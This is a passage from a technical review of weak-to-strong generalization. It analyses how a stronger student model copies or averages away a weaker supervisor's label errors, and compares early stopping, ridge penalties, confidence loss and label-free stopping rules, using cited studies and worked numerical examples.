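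Much of the research on wrong labels uses random errors. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* proves that this happens even in a linear classifier, when the data have nearly as many dimensions as examples. The wrong labels gain influence once the model has fitted the correct ones, as in Oh and colleagues' account of forgetting. The model then memorizes them using the many directions unrelated to the task.

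Memorizing labels in this way doesn't give a network a definite rule for new inputs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels still made substantially different predictions on unseen images.

### Equal error rates with different results

Burns and colleagues used SciQ, a set of science questions, to test the effect of error type. Their supervisors and students were linear classifiers trained on the internal features that a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for each question. Each supervisor used only the first part of the feature list, while its student used those features and more, so the student could in principle reproduce its supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples with true labels and then labeled another 13,000 for the students.

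With these fully imitable labels, students hardly improved on their supervisors. The students agreed with their supervisors on far more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have been copying errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training included a light penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels and flipped some of them at random to match the supervisors' error rates. The students were now substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips, which means it averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

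This mixture is probably the most realistic of the three cases. It may also explain why adding random noise to ordinary weak labels didn't make the student more accurate in the end when Burns and colleagues tried it elsewhere in the same paper. The noise did make the supervisor harder to imitate, especially early in training.

The SciQ test compares classifiers that have already been fitted, so it doesn't show how they change during training. To study that change, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels with the same error rate but different wrong answers. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved for a while and then began to learn its errors. This overfitting came much faster when the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts, a pattern that is very easy to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout the run.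 The published curves cover only three datasets and plot agreement with the labels instead of true accuracy, but they are still the most direct evidence from language models that the late decline depends on the kind of errors as well as their number.

In an extreme version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak label as the user's opinion, so the student could match its supervisor by copying the label from the prompt. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks.

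Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, generated labels much as weak-to-strong experiments do, by training models on half of a dataset and having them label the other half. They compared these labels with labels flipped at random at the same error rate. Most training methods did worse with the model-made labels on two binary tasks, telling cats from dogs and classifying scans of lymph node tissue, but most did better with them on a task with 100 classes.

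Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model choosing between two classes makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between them, where a student most needs correct labels. With 100 classes, a model usually confuses similar ones, such as two mammals, so its labels still distinguish mammals from vehicles. The language tasks in the OpenAI experiments all have two classes, so they resemble the case where model-made errors do more harm. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) likewise found that networks handled uniformly random errors easily and that errors depending on the input did more harm than errors depending only on the class.

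Whether the student can copy an error also depends on the student. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

### How many errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. On a task with two possible answers, agreement has a simple relation to accuracy. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the student repeats, and c the share of its wrong answers that the student copies. Then

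agreement = wr + (1 − w)c

student's accuracy = wr + (1 − w)(1 − c)

The second line holds because, with two answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Subtracting it from the first gives

agreement − student's accuracy = (1 − w)(2c − 1)

So agreement is higher than the student's accuracy exactly when the student copies more than half of the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues found that agreement under ordinary fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Adding a loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions reduced agreement, mainly on inputs that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of this method's most successful cases on the language tasks, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so by the formula the student copied fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

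Surprisingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did on language tasks, chess and reward modeling, and the trend was strongest on the supervisors' errors. On the language tasks, the trend also held when the researchers measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers.

Burns and colleagues state that they did not use early stopping here, but their appendix makes this less clear, since it describes stopping on held-out weak labels for the language tasks. Such stopping is an unlikely reason for the low agreement, because it favors the checkpoint that best matches the supervisor, and the chess and reward modeling students show the same trend without early stopping.

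Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. They point to earlier distillation studies where models with enough capacity still failed to match another model's predictions. The amount of data seems to matter a lot, since Busbridge and colleagues' larger students eventually matched their teachers.

### Why larger students can decline more and copy less

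The late decline in the accuracy curves appeared when the student was much larger than its supervisor. This seems surprising at first, because if larger students copy fewer errors, one might expect them to lose less accuracy.

But the trend in agreement at the end of training is across different students, while a decline happens within one student during training, so both trends can hold at once. For example, suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, and both students repeat 97% of its right answers.

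| Student | Supervisor's errors copied | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, at its peak and at the end | 90% | 62.2% | 94.2% |
| Large, at its peak | 50% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Large, at the end | 62% | 73.4% | 83.0% |

The large student loses 4.8 points of accuracy late in training because it copies more of the label errors. It still ends up copying far fewer than the small student. The small student copies most of the errors from the start, so its accuracy never reaches a peak and then declines.

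The data show that larger students end with lower agreement and that pairs far apart in size decline more, but not why. One possible explanation is that a larger gap leaves the student more accuracy to lose. The small student in the example is only 2.2 points above its supervisor, so becoming an exact copy would lower its accuracy by only 2.2 points. This could explain why declines are small in closely matched pairs, but not why accuracy in those pairs typically kept rising. It is also a less convincing explanation for declines in PGR, which already divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

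Larger students may also get further through training in the same number of steps, as wider networks do in the fixed-feature theory when the step size stays the same. If so, a small student might also start to decline with longer training.

Some of the small students' agreement may also come from errors they would have made without copying. The models in these experiments had the same architecture and pretraining dataset, so a small student may have got many of the same questions wrong as its supervisor before it saw any weak labels. A larger student would have got more of them right. Agreement would then fall with size even if students of every size were equally likely to copy a wrong label.

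*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similar the student and supervisor are before weak-to-strong training, and attributes the gain to their complementary knowledge. In its example, a student with 60% accuracy learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. This is easier to explain if the two models were wrong on different questions. Li and Cai cite the study as evidence that the gain depends on how well the models complement each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

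Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring how often students of several sizes agree with the supervisor's errors, both before training and at every checkpoint. Copying would appear as a rise in agreement from each student's starting level.

### Large networks that memorize random labels without getting worse

If the student's errors come mostly from learnable patterns, a large network might be able to fit random labels completely without losing accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found roughly this in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*

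They trained networks from scratch on 7,000 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles (20% of the total), each labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. They used the automobiles to track memorization, since a network can match those labels only by storing them. They measured accuracy on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs. The networks had from about one to about 100 adjustable parameters per training image, and most trained for 1,500 epochs, or 82,500 steps.

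Networks that were small, shallow or had fixed features followed the usual account of early stopping: their test error fell at first, then rose as they learned the random automobile labels. The larger, deeper networks showed almost no such rise, and they reached their best test accuracy only after they had classified every automobile according to its random label.

A network might do this by keeping automobiles separate from the real task, so Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also put the random labels on some of the cats and dogs. At the two larger sizes, the deep networks still reached their lowest error after memorizing all the random labels, although some got visibly worse afterward. About half of these random labels would have been correct by chance, so only about 10% of all labels were wrong.

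The main pattern also held under changes to the loss, the optimizer and the batch size. In further runs with one deep network, the researchers raised the share of random labels to as much as 80%. Final accuracy varied a lot, but memorizing the labels caused no substantial late decline. The training loss was still positive when the runs ended, so the experiments can't rule out a decline much later.

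### Three kinds of kernel

To find out when training to convergence can be best, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyzed a simpler student with fixed features. Each training label follows a linear rule with probability 1 − ε and is a coin flip otherwise. The student follows gradient flow with a kernel that depends only on the dot product of two inputs.

With many dimensions and a comparable number of examples, such a kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. The linear part, of strength μ₁², lets the student apply what it learns about one input to others. The remaining part, of strength μ⋆², matters only when the kernel compares an input with itself, so it lets the student memorize an individual label with almost no effect on its predictions for other inputs.

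Early stopping improves on convergence exactly when

μ₁/μ⋆ > c(ε), where c(ε) = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This gives three regimes:

- Above the threshold, the linear part is too strong. Test error falls and then rises, so the student does best if it stops early.
- Below the threshold, the storage part is too strong. Test error keeps falling until the student has fitted every label, but it ends higher than it would with a better kernel.
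- At the threshold, the student also does best at convergence, and its error is then lower than that of any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

This happens because only the linear part's share of the fit affects new inputs. In a direction where the training inputs have variance s, that share is s/(s + b) once the student has fitted all its labels, where b = μ⋆²/μ₁². The storage part accounts for the rest. Low-variance directions are the most vulnerable to random labels, and a larger b reduces the influence of those labels.

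Stopping early also reduces their influence, because the student learns these directions last. This partly makes up for a b that is too small, but if b is already large enough, it only keeps the student from learning useful signal.

One example is the Gaussian kernel exp(−η(1 − u)), where u is the dot product of two inputs divided by the number of dimensions. The ratio μ₁/μ⋆ is about 1.18 for η = 1 and about 0.68 for the narrower kernel with η = 2. If 20% of labels are random, the threshold is about 0.83, so only the kernel with η = 1 needs early stopping. If 40% are random, the threshold falls to about 0.55 and both kernels need it.

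The number of examples doesn't affect the threshold, but affects how much stopping training early helps. The gain can be small. For one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examined in detail, the contours on their map of the gain run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

The theory shows that training to convergence can be optimal even when many labels are random. It doesn't explain how deep networks come to behave this way, since their features change during training, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave that question open.

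### Random labels compared with weak labels

These results refute the claim that wrong labels always make early stopping necessary. We can infer much less from them about weak supervision, because the random labels had no relation to the images, so a network could learn nothing from them that would apply to a new cat or dog.

A weak model's errors tend to follow patterns that apply to new inputs, and the kernel theory doesn't cover such errors. If they followed a linear rule of their own, the linear part of the kernel would carry them over to new inputs along with the truth. The threshold assumes random errors, so it would no longer determine whether stopping helps.

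Size also has opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. The late decline faded as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's networks became larger and deeper, whereas Burns and colleagues saw it when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The difference between random and systematic errors could explain this, and the language models that kept improving on randomly flipped labels support that explanation. But the training also differed. The image networks started from random weights and trained for hundreds of epochs or more, while the language models were already pretrained and then trained for only one or two.

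A more direct test would repeat the image experiment with labels from a small network that makes as many mistakes as the random labels contain. If the large networks then declined late in training, the kind of error would be the likely cause.

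## Early stopping compared with explicit regularization

Explicit regularization, the older alternative to early stopping, adds a penalty or constraint to training, which can then run to convergence. If a penalty could do everything early stopping does, a developer could add one and train for as long as is convenient without the late decline.

### The two filters

The simplest penalty is the ridge penalty. The student minimizes its average squared distance from the weak labels plus r times the sum of its squared weights, so a larger r means a stronger pull toward zero. With fixed features and unlimited data, the two methods learn these fractions of the supervisor's prediction in a direction with learning rate λ:

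- stopping at time t, no penalty: 1 − e^(−λt)
- ridge penalty r, trained to convergence: λ/(λ + r)

In a slow direction, where λ is small, the fractions are about λt and λ/r, which are equal if r = 1/t. With that choice of r, the stopped student has learned at least as much as the ridge student in every direction, and at most 30% more. This is why people often treat a training time of t as a ridge penalty of 1/t.

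The two students match much less closely in the part of the supervisor's prediction that they have not learned. When λt = 10, this unlearned part is 0.005% of the prediction in that direction for the stopped student and 9% for the ridge student. It shrinks exponentially with λt for the stopped student, but only in proportion to 1/(1 + λt) for the ridge student.

This difference matters when a student needs to learn the fast directions almost completely and the slow ones hardly at all. In the two-direction example, the useful feature has rate 1 and the useless one has rate 0.05. A student stopped after learning 95% of the useful feature has learned 14% of the useless one. A ridge student with a penalty weak enough to allow 95% of the useful feature learns 49% of the useless one.

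The table compares the errors of the two students when r = 1/t. The supervisor's error is 0.20.

| Penalty r | Ridge student's weights | Ridge student's error | Matching time t | Stopped student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, 0.02) | 0.360 | 1 | 0.245 |
| 0.2 | (0.67, 0.08) | 0.118 | 5 | 0.050 |
| 0.08 | (0.74, 0.15) | 0.091 | 12.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | (0.76, 0.20) | 0.097 | 20 | 0.104 |
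| 0.01 | (0.79, 0.33) | 0.154 | 100 | 0.198 |

The best ridge student, at r ≈ 0.08, has an error of about 0.091, compared with 0.050 for the best stopping time. If PGR is computed from squared error with a perfect ceiling, it is 0.55 for ridge and 0.75 for early stopping. A penalty therefore also produces a weak-to-strong gain here, but a smaller one, because any penalty strong enough to suppress the useless feature also shrinks the useful one.

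The advantage of early stopping over ridge regularization depends on how much faster the student learns the relevant direction than the others. In Medvedev and colleagues' linear networks with a million irrelevant directions, the student learns the relevant direction 10,000 times faster, and stopping early reduces an error of about 0.01 to about 0.0001. By the same filter formula, a ridge student with r ≈ 0.002 reaches about 0.00017, so either method removes nearly all of the supervisor's error.

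The comparison also depends on the measure. If the student only has to predict the answer's sign, only the ratio of its two weights matters, not their overall scale. A very strong penalty and a very short run both reduce that ratio to 0.025, where the student gets 0.8% of inputs wrong. Both methods therefore have the same best achievable accuracy in this example, and the ridge student's disadvantage comes entirely from predictions that are too small.

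### A separate penalty for each direction

A ridge penalty could reproduce the stopped student exactly if its strength varied by direction. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for r gives

r(λ) = λ/(e^(λt) − 1)

At t = 5 in the two-direction example, the equivalent penalty is 0.007 for the useful feature and 0.176 for the useless one, which is 26 times as heavy. The simple rule would set both penalties to 0.2, which is about right for the useless feature, which is learned slowly, but far too strong for the useful one, which is learned quickly.

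Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, prove that this equivalence holds for ordinary gradient descent on any finite dataset, with almost any step-size schedule. If the steps are very large, the equivalent penalty becomes negative in some directions, and the student overshoots in them. They also prove a partial converse, that unpenalized gradient descent can reach any ridge solution in a single step if each direction has its own step size. They don't recommend this for training, since it requires working out the directions first.

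A sufficiently detailed penalty can do anything early stopping does. Unlike a plain ridge penalty, early stopping varies the strength of regularization across directions, and gradient descent sets those strengths automatically from the learning speeds. This helps only if the directions learned fastest are the ones worth learning.

### Settings where a tuned penalty is best

A ridge penalty is a better choice than early stopping when no direction is more useful than another. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) studies a linear student that learns from noisy labels. The noise and the true weights are both Gaussian, and the weights are equally likely to point in any direction. In this setting, no algorithm has a lower average error than ridge regression with the right penalty, which is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio.

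With an SNR of 5, the error from early stopping is at most 3% higher than the optimum, and the difference is largest when there are as many examples as weights. These errors include the noise in the test labels, which no method can predict, so the relative difference in the avoidable error is larger.

The remaining difference arises because each direction has its own ideal stopping time. In suitable time units, this is

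t = log(1 + SNR × λ)/λ

With an SNR of 5, the ideal stopping time is about 0.8 for a direction with λ = 4, 1.8 for λ = 1 and 4.1 for λ = 0.1. No single stopping time is ideal for all three, but a single ridge penalty shrinks every direction by the right amount.

Stark and Steinberger (2025) make a similar assumption about the true weights in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*. They prove that, except in degenerate cases, unpenalized gradient descent never quite reaches the error of the best ridge student, even with the best stopping time. Their result would not hold if the true weights lined up with the direction in which the inputs vary most, as they do in the two-direction example. Medvedev and colleagues assume roughly this when they restrict the target to the student's first few directions.

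Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compare early stopping with a ridge penalty on classification with random label errors. For the kernels that need early stopping, they show that a converged student with the best ridge penalty is strictly more accurate than any stopped student, although the differences they plot are small. The penalty compensates exactly for a kernel whose linear part is too strong, which no stopping time can do. For the remaining kernels, the best choice is no penalty and no early stopping.

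### Comparisons across many problems

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani proved in 2019 that gradient flow stopped at t = 1/r has at most 1.69 times the error of ridge regression with penalty r, again assuming that the true weights have no preferred direction. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues removed that assumption in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025). They showed that, for a broad class of linear regression problems and any ridge penalty, gradient descent stopped at the right time has at most a constant times the error of ridge regression. The constant may be more than 1.69, but it doesn't grow with the number of examples.

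On some problems, even with the best penalty, ridge regression has a higher error than gradient descent stopped at the best time, by a factor that keeps growing with the amount of data. In these problems, the target lies mostly in the high-variance directions, which gradient descent learns first. Wu and colleagues measure this concentration with an exponent s. Once s exceeds 1, further concentration lowers the error that early stopping can guarantee but no longer helps ridge.

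For example, suppose the variance in the i-th direction falls as 1/i² and s = 3. With n examples, the worst-case error of the best stopped student then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−0.92), while the ridge student's shrinks no faster than n^(−0.80). At a million examples, ignoring constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 5.5.

The two sets of results are compatible. Ridge is optimal when the signal is spread evenly over the directions, but early stopping is only slightly worse in that case and can be much better when the signal is concentrated in the fast directions. In the theory of random feature networks, the weak-to-strong gain comes from that kind of concentration. If that theory holds for language models, early stopping should outperform a uniform penalty.

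But nearly all of these comparisons concern random noise in a finite dataset, not a supervisor's systematic errors. Advani and Saxe remark that a student can't overtrain if it sees each example only once, because every new example gives an unbiased estimate of how to reduce its true error. Their argument assumes that labels are right on average, so it doesn't rule out the decline seen within one epoch in reward modeling.

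A single pass through the data is also a form of regularization. Wu and colleagues compare it with full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses the whole dataset, and find that neither is always better. In one problem they constructed, the error after one pass with a shrinking step size falls roughly as log(n)/n, while the error of full-batch descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2), even with the best stopping time. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these rates give about 0.001 and 0.16. A student fine-tuned for one epoch is closer to the single-pass case than to the full-batch case that most theories of early stopping assume.

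*Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (Hucker, Reiß and Stark, 2025) extends the comparison to conjugate gradients, another iterative method for linear regression. When stopped at the best point, this method also matches the error of gradient flow and ridge regression up to a constant factor, so the benefit of early stopping isn't limited to gradient descent.

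Unlike these settings, fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. Plain weight decay, the usual form of ridge penalty in neural networks, pulls the weights toward zero and so works against what the model learned in pretraining. Stopping early leaves the weights near their starting values, so a penalty on the distance from those values is a closer explicit equivalent.

Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, study a model that learns many tasks in sequence. They compare unpenalized gradient descent, taking a fixed number of steps per task, with a penalty that discourages the model from moving away from the weights it had after the previous task. With the best step size, gradient descent's error approaches that of the best penalty as the number of tasks grows. They also prove that a uniform penalty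 is inadequate when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the target differs from the starting weights in only a few coordinates.

### Using a penalty and a stopping time together

A developer can use both early stopping and an explicit penalty. In Stark and Steinberger's setting, the student's error falls and then rises without a penalty, but a penalty of at least (σ²/τ²)(d/n) makes it fall for the whole run, so there is no need to stop early. Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, τ² the expected squared length of the true weights, d the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. This threshold is also the penalty at which the converged student does best. Sonthalia and colleagues independently found, for more general step-size schedules, that early stopping doesn't help when the penalty is large enough.

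Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's analysis has the same structure. Stopping helps only while the penalty is below

μ₁²/c² − μ⋆²

where μ₁² and μ⋆² are the strengths of the kernel's linear and storage parts, and c is the threshold for the given share of random labels. This cutoff is also the best penalty for a converged student. For the Gaussian kernel with η = 1 and 20% random labels, it is about 0.27.

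In the two-direction example, by contrast, early stopping still helps a student trained with r = 0.08, the best penalty for a converged student. Its error falls to about 0.074 near t = 5 and then rises to 0.091. Without the penalty, its error would have fallen further, to 0.050. A stronger penalty makes the late rise smaller but never removes it, because the student always ends training by learning more of the useless feature.

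Whether a penalty can replace early stopping depends on which directions contain the errors. When random noise and the signal are both present in every direction, the right penalty stops the student at the right place. When the slow directions contain only the supervisor's errors, a student trained with a uniform penalty still learns some of those errors and loses some of the signal.

### Correcting a supervisor that had too little regularization

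A penalty can also explain a gain unrelated to fast and slow directions. Moniri and Hassani consider a supervisor and a student that are both linear models with a plain ridge penalty. The inputs vary equally in all d dimensions, and the target is equally likely to point in any direction. The supervisor learns from n examples with noisy true labels, and the student learns from fresh inputs labeled by the supervisor. Both models train to convergence.

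If the target's squared length is 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student can beat the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was smaller than this. What the student then needs depends on how much data it has:

- If the student has more examples than dimensions, any penalty between zero and some upper limit gives it a lower error than the supervisor's.
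- If it has fewer examples than dimensions (an over-parameterized student), the penalty must be above a lower limit as well as below an upper one, and for some supervisors no penalty works.

Suppose a supervisor trains with no penalty on twice as many examples as dimensions, and the noise variance is 0.5. By their formula, its error is 0.50, excluding noise in the test labels. A student that also has twice as many examples as dimensions beats it with any penalty up to about 1.3, and reaches an error of 0.38 with a penalty near 0.25. But the supervisor's error would have been 0.28 if it had used the best penalty, also 0.25, so the student recovers only part of what the supervisor lost by training without one.

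A student with half as many examples as dimensions can't beat this supervisor at all. If the noise variance is 0.9 instead, the supervisor's error is 0.90, and the student can beat it with a penalty between about 0.07 and 14. According to Moniri and Hassani, an over-parameterized student loses some of the information in the supervisor's predictions, so it needs more regularization to beat the supervisor.

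The result by Advani and Saxe helps to explain why the student can't outperform a well-tuned supervisor here. All of the student's information about the target comes from the supervisor's predictions, which are based on the supervisor's training data. No algorithm can on average do better with that data than ridge regression with the best penalty, which the supervisor has already used.

This doesn't contradict the gains Medvedev and colleagues found, because their supervisor's errors came from having too few units, not from poor training. Moniri and Hassani show that a student can outperform even an optimally tuned supervisor if the student's penalty varies between directions in a way that suits the task. They suggest that a strong model might get such a penalty from its architecture or from better pretraining. Early stopping with suitable features is another way to get one.

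*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the gain grows with the amount of data when the supervisor and student are both random feature networks with a ridge penalty. A scaling law describes how error falls as data grow, often as a power of the number of examples, n. For instance, if the supervisor's error falls as n^(−0.25) and the student's as n^(−0.5), a hundred times more data divides the supervisor's error by about 3 and the student's by 10.

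They find that the student can't improve the exponent if the supervisor was optimally tuned. If the supervisor was not optimally tuned and most of its error comes from noise, the student can always improve the exponent with a suitable penalty and number of features. If most of the error comes from bias instead, the student can do so only in some cases. The student may achieve the best possible exponent even when the supervisor's error does not shrink with more data.

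The ridge penalty matters for this result because Ildiz and colleagues had found that a student without one could not improve the exponent in linear regression. The analysis covers only the converged student, so it does not describe a peak or decline. In Medvedev and colleagues' setup, by contrast, the gain can come only from early stopping.

### Regularization trials with language models

In practice, ordinary regularization has done little for language models. Burns and colleagues tried several standard methods and report the results briefly in an appendix:

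- Stronger weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave no significant improvement.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each layer to a small number of directions, gave none at any of the ranks they tried.
- Averaging the model's weights over the course of training did not help.
- Training only the final layer first and then the whole model, a method meant to protect pretrained features, didn't help either.

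They describe these experiments as preliminary and note that they did not tune each method optimally. The published results don't include accuracy curves for these runs, so we can't rule out that a penalty reduced the late decline but also lowered the peak, leaving the final score nearly unchanged. The standard recipe for the language tasks already included weak-label early stopping. If the trials on those tasks followed it, they measured what a penalty adds to early stopping, not whether a penalty could replace it.

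Burns and colleagues suggest another reason in a footnote. Their students tended to be bad at imitating the weak labels, so regularization might matter more for students that can imitate their labels well, as future models may be able to do with human labels.

Weight decay might also fail even with careful tuning, for two theoretical reasons. It pulls weights toward zero instead of their pretrained values, and it applies the same strength in every direction. LoRA avoids the first problem because it limits only the change from the pretrained model. But representing a supervisor's crude habits may take no more directions than representing the task, in which case limiting the number of directions, as LoRA does, would not stop the model from learning those habits.

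A useful trial would train students with several penalties, including one on the distance from the pretrained weights, for several lengths of time and score every checkpoint on true labels. A penalty could replace early stopping if it removed the decline and the final accuracy matched the best unpenalized checkpoint, but not if it also lowered the peak, as in the two-direction example.

Confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers, was the one kind of regularization that clearly helped Burns and colleagues on the language tasks. It converts the student's current probability for each example into a hard yes or no, using a cutoff that makes half of each batch a yes. The training target is α times this hard answer plus (1 − α) times the weak label. Over the first 20% of training, α rises steadily from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the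 weak label is "yes, 0.7", the student's hard answer is no, and α = 0.75, the target is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, a fairly confident no.

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. For pairs with a large gap, the loss also removed most of the advantage of oracle early stopping over weak-label early stopping.

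A ridge penalty shrinks the student's predictions, whereas the confidence loss makes them more extreme. The confidence loss is more like early stopping, because once α reaches 0.5, a weak label with any uncertainty can no longer outweigh the student's own hard answer. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. After that, the weak labels can still influence the student by changing how confident the targets are, but they have most of their influence at the start.

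The method therefore depends on the student's predictions being mostly right by the time they outweigh the supervisor's labels. If the student has already learned a wrong rule from the supervisor, the loss will reinforce it. Setting the cutoff also requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, which Burns and colleagues consider practical only for classification with few classes. They tried simpler losses that push predicted probabilities away from 0.5. These helped in early experiments that trained only a final layer, but generally performed worse than the main version in full fine-tuning.

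## Choosing when to stop without true labels

If a student's accuracy peaks partway through training, oracle early stopping keeps the checkpoint from the peak. It finds that checkpoint using the true test answers, which Burns and colleagues describe as cheating. The method can therefore measure how much accuracy is lost after the peak, but a developer without true labels couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

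### Why weak labels favor the last checkpoint

The developer can hold out some of the weak labels and keep the checkpoint that matches them best. In the two-direction example, the student's distance from its supervisor falls throughout training, so this rule picks the last checkpoint, however long the run.

Accuracy has the same problem. On a task with two possible answers, each additional supervisor error that the student copies adds one question on which the two agree and removes one that the student answers correctly.

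Held-out weak labels can still reveal memorization, because memorization can make a student's answers to new questions erratic. Suppose a student is 75% accurate and agrees with its supervisor on 85% of held-out questions, and memorization then reverses a random 5% of its answers. Its accuracy would fall by 2.5 points and its measured agreement by 3.5 points. This is probably why stopping based on weak labels helped students somewhat on the language tasks, although it still left them about 10 PGR points below the oracle.

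Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, worked out when validation on wrong labels is safe. If there are two classes and each label has the same probability η of being flipped, then

error on noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

With η = 0.2, true errors of 10% and 20% are measured as 26% and 32%. The better model still has the lower measured error, so we can pick the right checkpoint if we have enough noisy labels. Toner and Storkey prove that only uniform random noise of this kind guarantees the right choice for every dataset and every set of models.

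In experiments, the rule worked far more widely than the theory predicts. Across ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions, stopping on noisy labels did about as well as stopping on clean ones in 93% of cases, even when the noise favored particular wrong classes. But in these datasets the correct label was still the most likely one for any given image. When Toner and Storkey raised the noise beyond that point, the two rules immediately gave different results. A weak supervisor violates this condition on every input it gets wrong, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

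Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested a case closer to weak-to-strong training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on eight English datasets with labels from sources such as keyword rules. Using weakly labeled validation data to choose the training settings, including when to stop, worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Watching the student's predictions

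Another approach uses no validation data. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, which counts how many training examples receive a different prediction from one epoch to the next. The count falls while the network learns the main patterns. When the network begins to fit the wrong labels, its predictions become unstable even on correctly labeled examples, and the count rises. Label Wave smooths the count over several epochs and stops training at its first minimum.

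The method came within one percentage point of the best checkpoint's accuracy in all the reported settings, which were mostly image tasks and included errors made by human labelers. On one dataset with 40% random errors, it reached 81.6% accuracy. Holding out 5% of the noisy data for validation gave 80.3%, and holding out 30% gave 77.4%, partly because less data remained for training. Yuan and colleagues note that the method fails when there is little or no label noise, because the count may then have no minimum. Early stopping may not be needed then, however.

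Language-model students usually train for only one or two epochs, too few for a count made once per epoch to be useful. A developer could instead check predictions on a fixed set of inputs every hundred steps or so. A harder problem is that a student can adopt a systematic error without any period of instability.

The two-direction example shows this. Its predictions are numbers, so the closest equivalent to Label Wave's count is the average squared change in the predictions per unit of time:

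(0.8e^(−t))² + (0.02e^(−0.05t))²

This falls throughout training, so it has no minimum, but it bends at about t = 3.9, where the slow feature begins to account for most of the change. Stopping there would give an error of 0.052, almost the best possible. But if the useless feature were the fast one, the curve would have a similar bend at about t = 2.4, and stopping there would give an error of 0.96, nearly five times the supervisor's. To rely on the bend, the developer would have to know already that the student learns the useful feature first.

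### The information that unlabeled data lack

No amount of unlabeled data can fill this gap. Let a(x) and b(x) be the predictions of two checkpoints and y(x) the true answer. The difference between their squared errors is

E[a²] − E[b²] − 2E[y(a − b)]

The developer can estimate the first two terms from unlabeled inputs, but the last one depends on the true answers.

Li and Cai give an example where this affects whether to train on weak labels at all. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so it learns 2u + z. If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse than its supervisor. If the truth is −½u − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better. The inputs and both models' predictions are identical in the two cases. Li and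 Cai prove that without true labels, any procedure for telling whether the student gained must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

The analysis covers linear students, including those trained by gradient descent for a preset time, but applies to fine-tuned language models only approximately. The formula above holds for any two models, though, so a stopping rule that uses no true labels must rely on an assumption about the task. Label Wave assumes that harmful fitting makes predictions unstable, and a rule based on the bend in the curve assumes that the student learns useful features first.

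Stopping times derived from theory also rest on assumptions. The stopping time in *From Linear to Nonlinear* depends on the strength of the easy signal and the share of inputs that contain it, and nobody knows either for a real dataset. For the random feature networks Medvedev and colleagues studied, a developer could use unlabeled inputs to estimate the learning speeds, but not to find which directions the target uses.

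An approximate stopping time might be good enough. In the two-direction example, stopping at half the best time gives an error of about 0.07, and stopping at twice the best time gives 0.065. Both are much closer to the best error of 0.050 than to the supervisor's 0.20. But the theorems usually give the time only up to an unknown constant, so an estimate based on them could be off by much more than a factor of two.

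### The cost of a trusted set

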